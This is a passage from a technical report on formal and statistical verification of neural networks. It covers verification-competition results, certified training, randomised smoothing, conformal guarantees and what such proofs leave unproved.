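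The number of varying inputs matters for a similar reason. Suppose a neuron reads n inputs with weights of size 1/√n, a scale that keeps its typical value about the same for any n. If every input can change by ε, the neuron's sum can change by ε√n, which is about 2ε for 5 inputs, 55ε for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and 388ε for 150,528 inputs. The effect builds up more gradually in early convolutional layers, where neurons read only small patches. Splitting the input ranges instead of the neurons also becomes impractical. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs gives 32 boxes, but for 3,072 inputs the number of boxes has 925 digits.

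The ReluSplitter benchmark tests this mechanism directly. It rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty therefore depends on how the network represents the function, as well as on the function itself.

### How the verifier competition works

Much of the evidence on what verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition. Its rules are nearly identical for 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 2026 (Ladner and colleagues). Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The person who proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which can total at most six hours.

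A tool scores 10 points for a correct "proved" or "violated", scores nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. They run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the others go into an extended track.

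Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones, with 3,618 instances in total. Seven benchmarks moved from the extended track to the regular one, including those for VGG-16, a large image classifier, and vision transformers. α,β-CROWN won both years, scoring 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points in the regular track in 2025 and 2,344.0 of 2,400 in 2026.

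In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. This rate can't be applied to the questions engineers might ask, because about a third of the solved instances came from a single benchmark of very small text classifiers. The people who propose benchmarks also choose instances of suitable difficulty, and developers can adapt their tools to the benchmarks in advance.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on benchmarks with very different inputs.

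| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Allowed change | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | Part of the state space | 186 of 186 | 139 proved, 47 violated, of 186 |
| cersyve (safety of controllers) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | The whole state space | 12 of 12 | 6 proved, 6 violated, of 12 |
| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic) | 2 | 17,000–67 million | Both inputs from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 | 20 proved, 12 violated, of 32 |
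| safeNLP (text) | 30 | 4,000 | A box around rewordings of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 proved, 662 violated, of 1,080 |
| MetaRoom (indoor camera) | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | Camera shifts of about 10⁻⁵ m, or tiny rotations | 99 of 100 | 93 proved, 6 violated, of 100 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel value by up to 1/255 | 125 of 200 | 123 proved, 0 violated, of 200 |
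| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 905,000–1.7 million | Every pixel value by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 43 of 45 | 0 proved, 36 violated, of 45 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 | 18 proved, 0 violated, of 18 |

Small differences in VNN-COMP results between years do not measure progress. According to the competition's website, proposers should generate test instances from a random seed, so the instances can change each year. Kaulen and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress.

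### Few varying inputs

The claim that proofs reach only simple inputs holds up best when "simple" means that few inputs vary. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances of ACAS Xu with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Reluplex had sometimes run out of time on this collision-avoidance problem. Three tools also solved all of cersyve, whose properties cover every controller state within stated bounds. A proof of such a property is a much stronger guarantee than a proof of local robustness around one example.

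The number of parameters matters less than one might expect. Networks in TLLVerifyBench have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every instance. The parameter count is somewhat misleading, because many of the weights are zero. A better example is the cGAN benchmark, whose networks have up to 68 million parameters. In each network, a generator draws a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the rest of the scene, and a second part estimates that distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 instances, in which thousands of pixels vary but all depend on the same five numbers.

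Researchers can simplify image problems by putting an image generator in front of the network, so that the inputs are a few numbers instead of pixels. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Sydney Katz and colleagues, does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the scene. The LinearizeNN benchmark uses a network from this paper, and nine tools solved all 60 instances. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

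VGG-16 is an exception, because α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties even though the network takes 150,528 inputs. Some of the properties allow only one pixel to change, but others allow every pixel to change, so a large number of varying inputs does not rule out a proof.

### Small changes around one example

The vision transformer benchmark allows each pixel value to change by 1/255, one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each. The benchmark excludes images that a simple bounding method could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, so the remaining images are hard to verify but likely to be robust.

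Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200. This result needs caution because a tool loses points for a wrong "proved" only if someone finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's creators had removed most of the images that have one. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 photographs, which retains some known counterexamples, ACT proved only 35 of 200 properties.

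The 2025 results conflict more clearly. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, a tool called NNV returned "proved" for 190 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. The two tools therefore gave contradictory answers on at least 19 instances. Under an alternative scoring that tolerated small rounding differences in counterexamples, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's results across the regular track as incorrect.

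MetaRoom tests whether a classifier keeps recognising an indoor object when the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera would normally move much further between two frames. The movement has only one dimension, but the specification converts it into a range for each pixel value and lets all 5,376 vary independently. The resulting set includes many images that no camera position would produce, so a larger movement would quickly make the set very wide.

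When the changes are larger, verifiers often find counterexamples instead of proofs. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks in 2025 or 2026, while α,β-CROWN found 43 violations in the first year and 36 in the second. These networks are also unusual because their weights or activations can only be +1 or −1.

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) found a similar pattern with more ordinary networks. The study ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier research, with 100 images per network. It used the verifiers' default settings, as an ordinary user probably would. The main analysis used ε = 0.012, or about 3/255. The table covers ReLU networks without pooling layers and shows how many instances at least one of the three graphics-processor verifiers solved.

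| Images | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,180 | 128 | 192 | 2,500 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 102 | 2,262 | 136 | 2,500 |

The verifiers settled about 95% of the CIFAR-10 instances, but only 4% were proofs. All three verifiers agreed on 1,048 of these instances, and every one was a violation. For photographs, then, the main obstacle to a proof was usually that the network did not have the property, rather than a lack of computing power.

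### Properties that someone can write as inequalities

The property a verifier checks must be written as numerical comparisons. This is easy to do for a classifier but harder for an object detector, which outputs many possible boxes. One competition benchmark requires at least one box to keep detecting the same object with sufficient confidence. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 such properties for a simplified YOLO detector with a much smaller network at its core.

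When the specification format cannot express a property, researchers can often build the missing part into the network. Checking physical limits in a power-grid benchmark requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 did not support. The benchmark's networks therefore include added layers that compute how much each limit is violated, so the property only has to bound the violation by a threshold. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the benchmark's 69 instances in 2026.

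The same approach works for some changes that have no convenient formula. In another benchmark, a trained generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the specification sets ranges for the generator's inputs. Six tools solved all 72 instances in 2026. VNN-LIB 2.0, released that year, also allows nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks.

The format is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but someone still has to know what to specify. No set of inequalities over pixels defines a pedestrian, and using a generator would only substitute whatever it had learned about pedestrians for the missing definition. A network may also violate a sensible property. In a benchmark introduced in 2026 to test whether the outputs of the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

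### Training networks to be verifiable

Many properties fail because the network is not robust, so developers can try to train one that is. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples. Certified training instead calculates an upper bound on the worst error anywhere in the perturbation set, usually by interval arithmetic, and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound.

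For example, suppose the score for "car" exceeds the score for "lorry" by 1 on a photograph of a car, but interval arithmetic shows only that the difference stays above −0.5 across the perturbation set. Ordinary training would count the image as correct, while certified training would penalise the network until the bound rises above zero. This favours networks whose robustness is easy to prove, because a loose bound receives the same penalty as a real violation.

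This reduces accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, a method that balances the interval bound against errors found by an attack. The verifier α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

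| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

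Ladner and colleagues give no results for the same networks with ordinary training, so the full loss of accuracy is unclear. But CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without this constraint commonly exceed 95% accuracy. In the table, raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the standard network's accuracy by 26 percentage points. At 8/255, a change that most people would hardly notice, the verifier can certify only about a third of the images.

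The larger ε also produces fewer timeouts, which suggests that heavier pressure from the bound makes networks easier to verify as well as less accurate. At 2/255, a developer can't tell which of the two networks is more robust, even after giving the verifier almost 17 minutes per image. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many timeouts. If every image that timed out were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

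Kaulen chose 60 instances from these tests for the competition, deliberately including many slow or unsolved ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, 27 by proof and 11 by finding a violation. No other tool solved more than 33.

### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, which contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The attention step multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which involves exponentials and a division. Suppose two numbers a and b each lie between −1 and 1. When both are 0, their product is 0, but the tightest convex relaxation of the product allows any value from −1 to 1. The corresponding relaxation of a ReLU neuron with the same input range is off by at most 0.5. A transformer contains many such products, and later layers build on their loose bounds.

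The vision transformer benchmark therefore uses two very small networks. One has two layers and the other three, each with three attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel. Both networks use batch normalisation, which relies on fixed values once training is over, instead of layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that changes with the input. They correctly classify only about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images. Even with these simplifications, no tool other than ACT proved more than 123 of the 200 properties in 2026.

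### Why text resists proof

Text poses a further problem, because words have no natural equivalent of a small numerical change, such as raising a pixel value from 128 to 129. Changing one letter may produce a harmless typing error or a different word, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The number of possible changes also grows quickly with the length of the sentence. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four acceptable substitutes, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, versions.

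Language models convert text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A verifier can work with ranges of these numbers, but someone has to decide which ranges correspond to sentences with the same meaning. The safeNLP benchmark provides such ranges for two tasks: recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, and recognising certain medical queries.

The benchmark uses a sentence and variations of it, made by changing letters or words or by asking a language model to rephrase it. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each version into an embedding, which in this benchmark has 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, gives the correct label to every point in the smallest box that contains all the embeddings.

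Two tools solved all 1,080 instances in 2026, with a limit of 20 seconds per instance. This is impressive for the small classifier, but it is little evidence of robustness to changes in text, because the proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpretation of the sentence. A new rewording may have an embedding outside the box, and the proof then doesn't apply to it.

The 662 violations are also hard to interpret. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, far more than the number of variations anyone generated. Much of the box may correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be a point that no user could produce by typing.

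These are still classifiers with two possible labels. A model that writes text produces a long sequence of words, and nobody has a set of inequalities that separates good medical advice from harmful advice. The safeNLP paper suggests a more modest use, in which a verified classifier filters inputs before they reach a larger system.

Researchers have begun to target larger language models. In the 2026 paper ZonoGPT, cited by Ladner and colleagues, members of the team behind the verifier NeuralSAT work towards a way to represent sets of values inside large GPT models. But no benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition contained a model that generates text. The extended track included a new benchmark for a multimodal model, on which α,β-CROWN and one other tool found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

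### A verifier written with a coding agent

That other tool was vibecheck, which came second in both tracks in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor. In the regular track it scored 2,278.6 points, 65 behind α,β-CROWN and 465 ahead of the third-placed tool. α,β-CROWN builds on research papers going back to 2018.

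Bak is an expert in the field, one of the competition's general chairs and a proposer of several of its benchmarks, so the result shows what a specialist can do with a coding agent. A beginner might not do as well, and even a specialist using a coding agent is not guaranteed a high place. For comparison, Bak's group also entered nnenum, a verifier it had developed over several years, which came eleventh.

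Verification could become more useful in practice if tools were cheaper to build. Developers could add support for unusual layers more quickly, or build a second verifier to check the first. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for vibecheck in the regular track, compared with one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. This is encouraging, but a false "proved" result usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

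Faster programming does not reduce the number of cases a proof may require, determine which property engineers should check, or make a fragile network robust. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, and it had difficulty with the benchmarks that were also hard for α,β-CROWN. It solved 111 of 200 vision transformer instances and 33 of 60 certified-training instances.

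## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

Deterministic verifiers scale poorly to large networks because the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. Randomised smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes a majority vote over the labels. The certificate applies to the result of the vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the form of the guarantee that most later work uses.

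### From votes to a radius

In this literature pixel values run from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. Adding Gaussian noise of size σ means adding to each value an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If f is the original network, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x. Let p be the probability of that label. If p is above one half, g returns the same label for every input within Euclidean distance

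R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the mean, that has a fraction p of the curve below it. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst network consistent with the observed vote. Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies "car", and an attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts every noisy copy by δ too. The vote for "car" falls fastest if the other 1% lies beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, because the copies then move straight towards it. That boundary is 2.33σ from x. The vote falls to 91% after a shift of one σ and to 50% after a shift of 2.33σ. It can't fall faster for any other network that starts at 99%, so g keeps its label for any shift shorter than 2.33σ. Since a network with such a boundary could exist, nobody can certify a larger radius from p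 alone.

The argument uses no fact about f except p, so the network's layers, activation functions and number of neurons are irrelevant. The evaluator only has to submit images and count labels. Cohen and colleagues could therefore certify a ResNet-50, a standard large image classifier, on full-size ImageNet photographs, which nobody had done with any other certified defence at the time.

### Estimating the vote

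Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. They run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. They run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From the count they compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, they return the label and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise they abstain.

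If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius drops from 1.163 to 1.145.

The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. When all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies the bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, even if f labels every possible image "car" and the true radius is infinite. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ, so certifying a much larger radius requires a larger σ.

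The 0.1% is the maximum chance that the noise drawn during certification leads to a radius that is too large, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the certificate is correct, no change within the radius, even one chosen by an attacker, alters the label of g. Random samples can support this claim because g averages over noisy copies of the input. Two nearby inputs have largely overlapping distributions of noisy copies, so the vote can't change abruptly between them, although the label of f can.

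### What the noise costs

The certificate therefore covers g, not f. The original network may still have an adversarial example right next to x, so the guarantee holds only if the deployed system votes on every input. With 100 copies per image, this took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction, and the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Computing a certificate took 110 seconds. An attacker can also try to make the system abstain by moving an image to a point inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied.

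The larger drawback is lower accuracy. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to an image of 150,528 numbers has a Euclidean size of about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius of 1.16. The network has to recognise images through this noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

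### Why the guarantee per pixel shrinks

A Euclidean limit allows large changes to a few numbers but only tiny changes to all of them, so for an image of d numbers, a certified radius R guarantees robustness only to L∞ changes of up to R/√d. For R = 1.16 and d = 150,528, this is 0.003, or about three quarters of a grey level, which is less than the smallest possible change to an image stored in whole grey levels.

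Two papers from 2020 showed that changing the kind of noise gains little for the L∞ norm, although Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds might suit other norms. Raising each of the d pixel values by ε raises their sum by εd, while independent noise typically moves the sum by only σ√d. A network that used only the sum could therefore detect the change once ε reached about σ/√d, and a certificate that assumes nothing about the network has to hold for that one too.

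In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) turned this into an upper limit for symmetric noise, independent and identically distributed across pixels. With two classes, σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and 150,528 numbers, their formula allows at most 2.3 grey levels, about three times what Gaussian noise achieves. Uniform noise does far worse, because its limit shrinks as 1/d rather than 1/√d.

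*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. It proves that a fixed L∞ guarantee for all networks needs noise whose variance grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Certifying the Euclidean radius and dividing by √d is therefore close to the best possible. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, Gaussian noise would need a σ of about 3.2 to reach the common benchmark of 8/255 on an image of 150,528 numbers, which is more than three times the distance from black to white.

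Larger images can tolerate more noise, though, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If someone enlarges a picture fourfold in each direction, averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so the picture stays recognisable when σ is four times as large. R then grows in proportion to √d, and the guarantee per pixel stays the same. This helps only if the task does not depend on fine detail.

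The theorems also allow for methods that use more information than the vote. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar limit for certificates based only on the probability of a correct label, and suggests collecting more information about the network. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the upper limit on the Euclidean radius that smoothing can certify also falls as 1/√d. They split each image into two smaller ones with m and n numbers and smooth these separately, which changes the rate to 1/√m + 1/√n. For equal halves that is about 2.8/√d, a useful gain, but the limit still shrinks as images grow.

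### Removing the noise before classifying

The most successful response to the loss of accuracy has been to denoise each noisy copy before classifying it. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues proposed doing this with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. They pick the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, use the model to estimate the clean image in one step, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as the network f, so the theorem applies unchanged, and developers can use a classifier that was not trained on noisy images.

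The denoiser sometimes makes errors, and the classifier then receives a picture unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, adjust the noise to make the classifier's error as large as they can, then train the classifier on the resulting pictures. They reported the best certified accuracies on ImageNet at the time. The table gives certified accuracy, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. The last column converts each radius into an L∞ limit for a picture made up of 150,528 numbers.

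| Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned, 2022 method | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Guaranteed change to every number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 68% (76%) | 74% (79%) | 0.3 grey levels |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 59% (76%) | 64% (79%) | 0.7 grey levels |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 39% (67%) | 40% (68%) | 1.3 grey levels |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 22% (67%) | 29% (68%) | 2.0 grey levels |

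The improvement since 2019 is large, though part of it comes from better classifiers. The improvement over the 2022 method is less certain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Certified accuracy still trades off against accuracy on clean images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses several denoising steps, reports that taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

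On small images, smoothing performs almost as well as deterministic proof, even for L∞ changes. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, which covers every L∞ change up to 2.3/255. The best of the specially trained networks in the 2026 verification competition reached 66.0% at 2/255, and its ordinary accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 75.2% for the smoothed network. Smoothing's main advantage is that it also works on networks far too large for deterministic proof.

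### Guarantees for most of a perturbation set

Sampling can also produce a guarantee for the original network, but a weaker one. The verifier NNV and its Python successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, offer a mode based on conformal inference, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe how it works:

1. The user chooses a probability distribution over the perturbation set. The tool samples inputs from it and trains a simpler model to imitate the network on them.
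2. A sound method computes a set that contains every output of the simpler model.
3. The tool draws new inputs from the same distribution, called the calibration set, and measures how far the two models' outputs differ on each.
4. It widens the output set by one of the largest differences and checks whether the widened set meets the specification.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the guarantee as one probability inside another. The inner probability, called coverage, is the chance that a new input from the chosen distribution produces an output inside the widened set. The outer probability, called confidence, is the chance that the calibration set was good enough for the stated coverage to hold. If the tool uses the second-largest difference, it needs 9,230 calibration inputs, the number Tumlin and colleagues used,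 for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence.

The method was tested on TinyYOLO, an object detector, with every pixel value allowed to change by up to 1/255. The tool returned "proved" for three properties chosen at random from 72, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each. The time depends on how long the network takes to run, not on how many neurons are unstable, so the method can handle networks on which sound analysis would never finish.

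But up to 0.1% of the perturbation set, measured by the chosen distribution, may still violate a "proved" property, and an attacker can search for those inputs. Smoothing avoids this weakness because it replaces the network with an average, whereas conformal inference keeps the original network. NNV's sound mode returns the same verdict for a real proof, so users need to know which mode produced it. SobolBox, another entrant in the 2026 competition, returned "proved" when the outputs it had sampled and optimised stayed within the specification. Ladner and colleagues quote its developer's description of these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

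A conformal guarantee covers all the pixels at once, which is an advantage when a network labels every pixel, as in outlining a lung on an X-ray. Smoothing certifies each pixel separately, so with a 0.1% chance of error per pixel, an image of 50,176 pixels could contain about 50 false certificates. Smoothing methods can correct for this, but their guarantees weaken as the number of pixels grows. Training the simpler model for the conformal approach becomes impractical when many pixels vary, so Hashemi and colleagues replace it with a block that needs no training. They build this block from a convex region around sampled outputs and place it at the end of the network.

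### Statistical certificates for language models

Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words, so certificates for language models usually concern how often a model behaves well on prompts from a stated distribution. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of requiring a system to respond safely, with probability at least 0.99, to prompts from a distribution designed to elicit harm. The evaluator draws N prompts independently from the distribution, counts the k safe responses, and computes a confidence interval for the true rate, commonly by the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for such counts.

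If no response is unsafe, 368 prompts are enough to put the lower end of the 95% interval for the rate of safe responses at the 99% target. If 5 out of 1,000 responses are unsafe, the interval runs from about 98.8% to 99.8%. The certificate then fails because the lower end is below 99%, even though the observed rate is 99.5%.

The 99% applies to prompts from the chosen distribution, and the 95% applies to the evaluator's draw of N prompts. An evaluator can't predict from either figure how the model will respond to a particular prompt. If one phrasing always produces an unsafe answer but accounts for only one in 100,000 prompts in the distribution, a test of 368 prompts will miss it more than 99% of the time, and a user who discovers it can repeat it at will.

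## What a proof about a network leaves unproved

The question put to a verifier may not be the one engineers care about. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists the inputs to formal verification as a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. A correct proof does not reveal a mistake in any of these.

### A stand-in for the requirement

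Nobody can define a pedestrian by inequalities over pixels, so researchers prove local robustness around labelled photographs. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) distinguishes this from verification against a formal specification. Without a specification, analysts can still define disturbances, such as a change in brightness, and try to prove that they do not affect the network's decisions.

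A ball of radius ε is a poor substitute for the real requirement because it leaves out almost every other picture of the same pedestrian and can include images that should have a different label. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 5 by 12 pixels, or 180 color values, and each value differs from the road behind by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the pedestrian with road changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √180, or about 1.3. Smoothing methods can certify some photographs at a radius of 2. For this image, a certificate of that radius would guarantee that the network still reports a pedestrian when the pedestrian has been replaced with road.

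The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks don't have this problem, because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds. One property that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Engineers can read this property and debate the requirement itself, including the threshold.

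Terrier describes a similar industrial case, a system that deals with ruptured anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms. Formal analysis established both the system's robustness to realistic disturbances of the input data and the domain in which it meets its specification.

### A generator as a model of the camera

The image generators in the cGAN and LinearizeNN benchmarks also give image networks physical inputs. In cGAN, the specification can compare the network's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead with the distance given to the generator. That comparison is much closer to the real requirement than a specification that covers only small changes to a photograph.

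The proof then depends on the generator. It doesn't cover images the generator can't produce, perhaps those with glare or a half-hidden vehicle. The generator may also draw the scene wrongly. If it draws a vehicle 20 metres away when the input distance is 25, a network passes if it answers 25, although an accurate reading of the picture would be 20.

Engineers can measure how closely the generator reproduces a set of real photographs. But this is evidence from a sample, so the whole argument no longer proves what the camera will see. Terrier suggests that when developers use a simulator to build a system, the simulator could itself serve as the formal specification. The simulator can identify every image that contains a pedestrian because it places the pedestrians in the scene. The resulting proof would hold for simulated pedestrians, and its value on a real street would depend on how well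 the simulator represents real pedestrians.

### Exact arithmetic and computer arithmetic

Many verification algorithms treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run networks with numbers of limited precision. The common single-precision format keeps about seven significant digits. Suppose a network computes

ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic the output is x. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding x changes nothing and the output is always 0. A verifier could correctly prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5, and the running network would violate the property every time.

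Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme network, though a dishonest supplier could build one. In most networks, rounding affects only the last few digits, but this can still change the verdict when an output is very close to the limit. The result also depends on the order in which numbers are added, which varies between chips and software libraries. In the 2025 verification competition, some counterexamples held on one kind of hardware and failed on another.

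Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that fell outside the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem. For example, the two-neuron network used earlier has a true maximum of y = 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the property y ≤ 2 holds. If the rules let x1 reach 1.00001, y can reach 2.00002, and a tool can submit a "counterexample" to a true property. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be marked correct.

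In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its limits exactly. They ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks, and sorted the results as follows:

- If the output met the counterexample conditions exactly, the tool received full points, and any tool that had returned "proved" received a penalty.
- If the output missed by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the result could not count against a tool that had returned "proved".

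This makes the competition's verdicts reproducible, but it does not determine what the network will do in a car with a different chip. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the implementation.

A verifier also makes rounding errors in its own calculations. It can allow for them by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic. Engineers deploying a network would also need to check that the proof assumes the same operations, in the same order, as the software that runs the network.

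### Testing and checking the verifier

Verifiers are large programs, and a programming error can make one report a property as proved when it is false. The tool ACT can detect such errors by comparing the verifier's bounds with actual runs of the network. For example, if the verifier calculates that a neuron's value stays between 0 and 2, but a sampled input produces a value of 2.3, the bound is wrong.

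SoundnessBench, a set of test problems from 2024, contains networks trained to have known counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual attacks. Any verifier that returns "proved" for such a network is wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers. The SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers, because its networks are built from logic puzzles. A verifier that passes these tests may still be unsound in other cases.

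A stronger approach is for the verifier to output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. In 2022, Isac and colleagues added this feature to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The two-neuron network shows the principle. The claim is that y never exceeds 2.5, and the verifier has split the inputs into three cases. In the case where h1 is off, y = h2, and the checker has these inequalities:

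h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, x1 ≤ 1, −x2 ≤ 1.

Adding the first inequality to half of each of the other two gives y ≤ 2, so y cannot exceed 2.5. The certificate for this case needs only the multipliers 1, ½ and ½. When both neurons are on, y = 2x1, and the multiplier 2 on x1 ≤ 1 gives the same bound. When only h1 is on, y = x1 + x2, and adding the two input limits gives y ≤ 2 again. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every input and that the upper line for h2 is valid.

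The checker doesn't have to search for good splits or slopes. It can also use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier no longer matters. People then only have to trust the checker, which is short enough to review carefully. But a certificate grows with the number of cases, and a hard problem may need millions of them. A valid certificate also doesn't address the difference between exact arithmetic and the arithmetic on the deployed chip.

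### From the network to the system it controls

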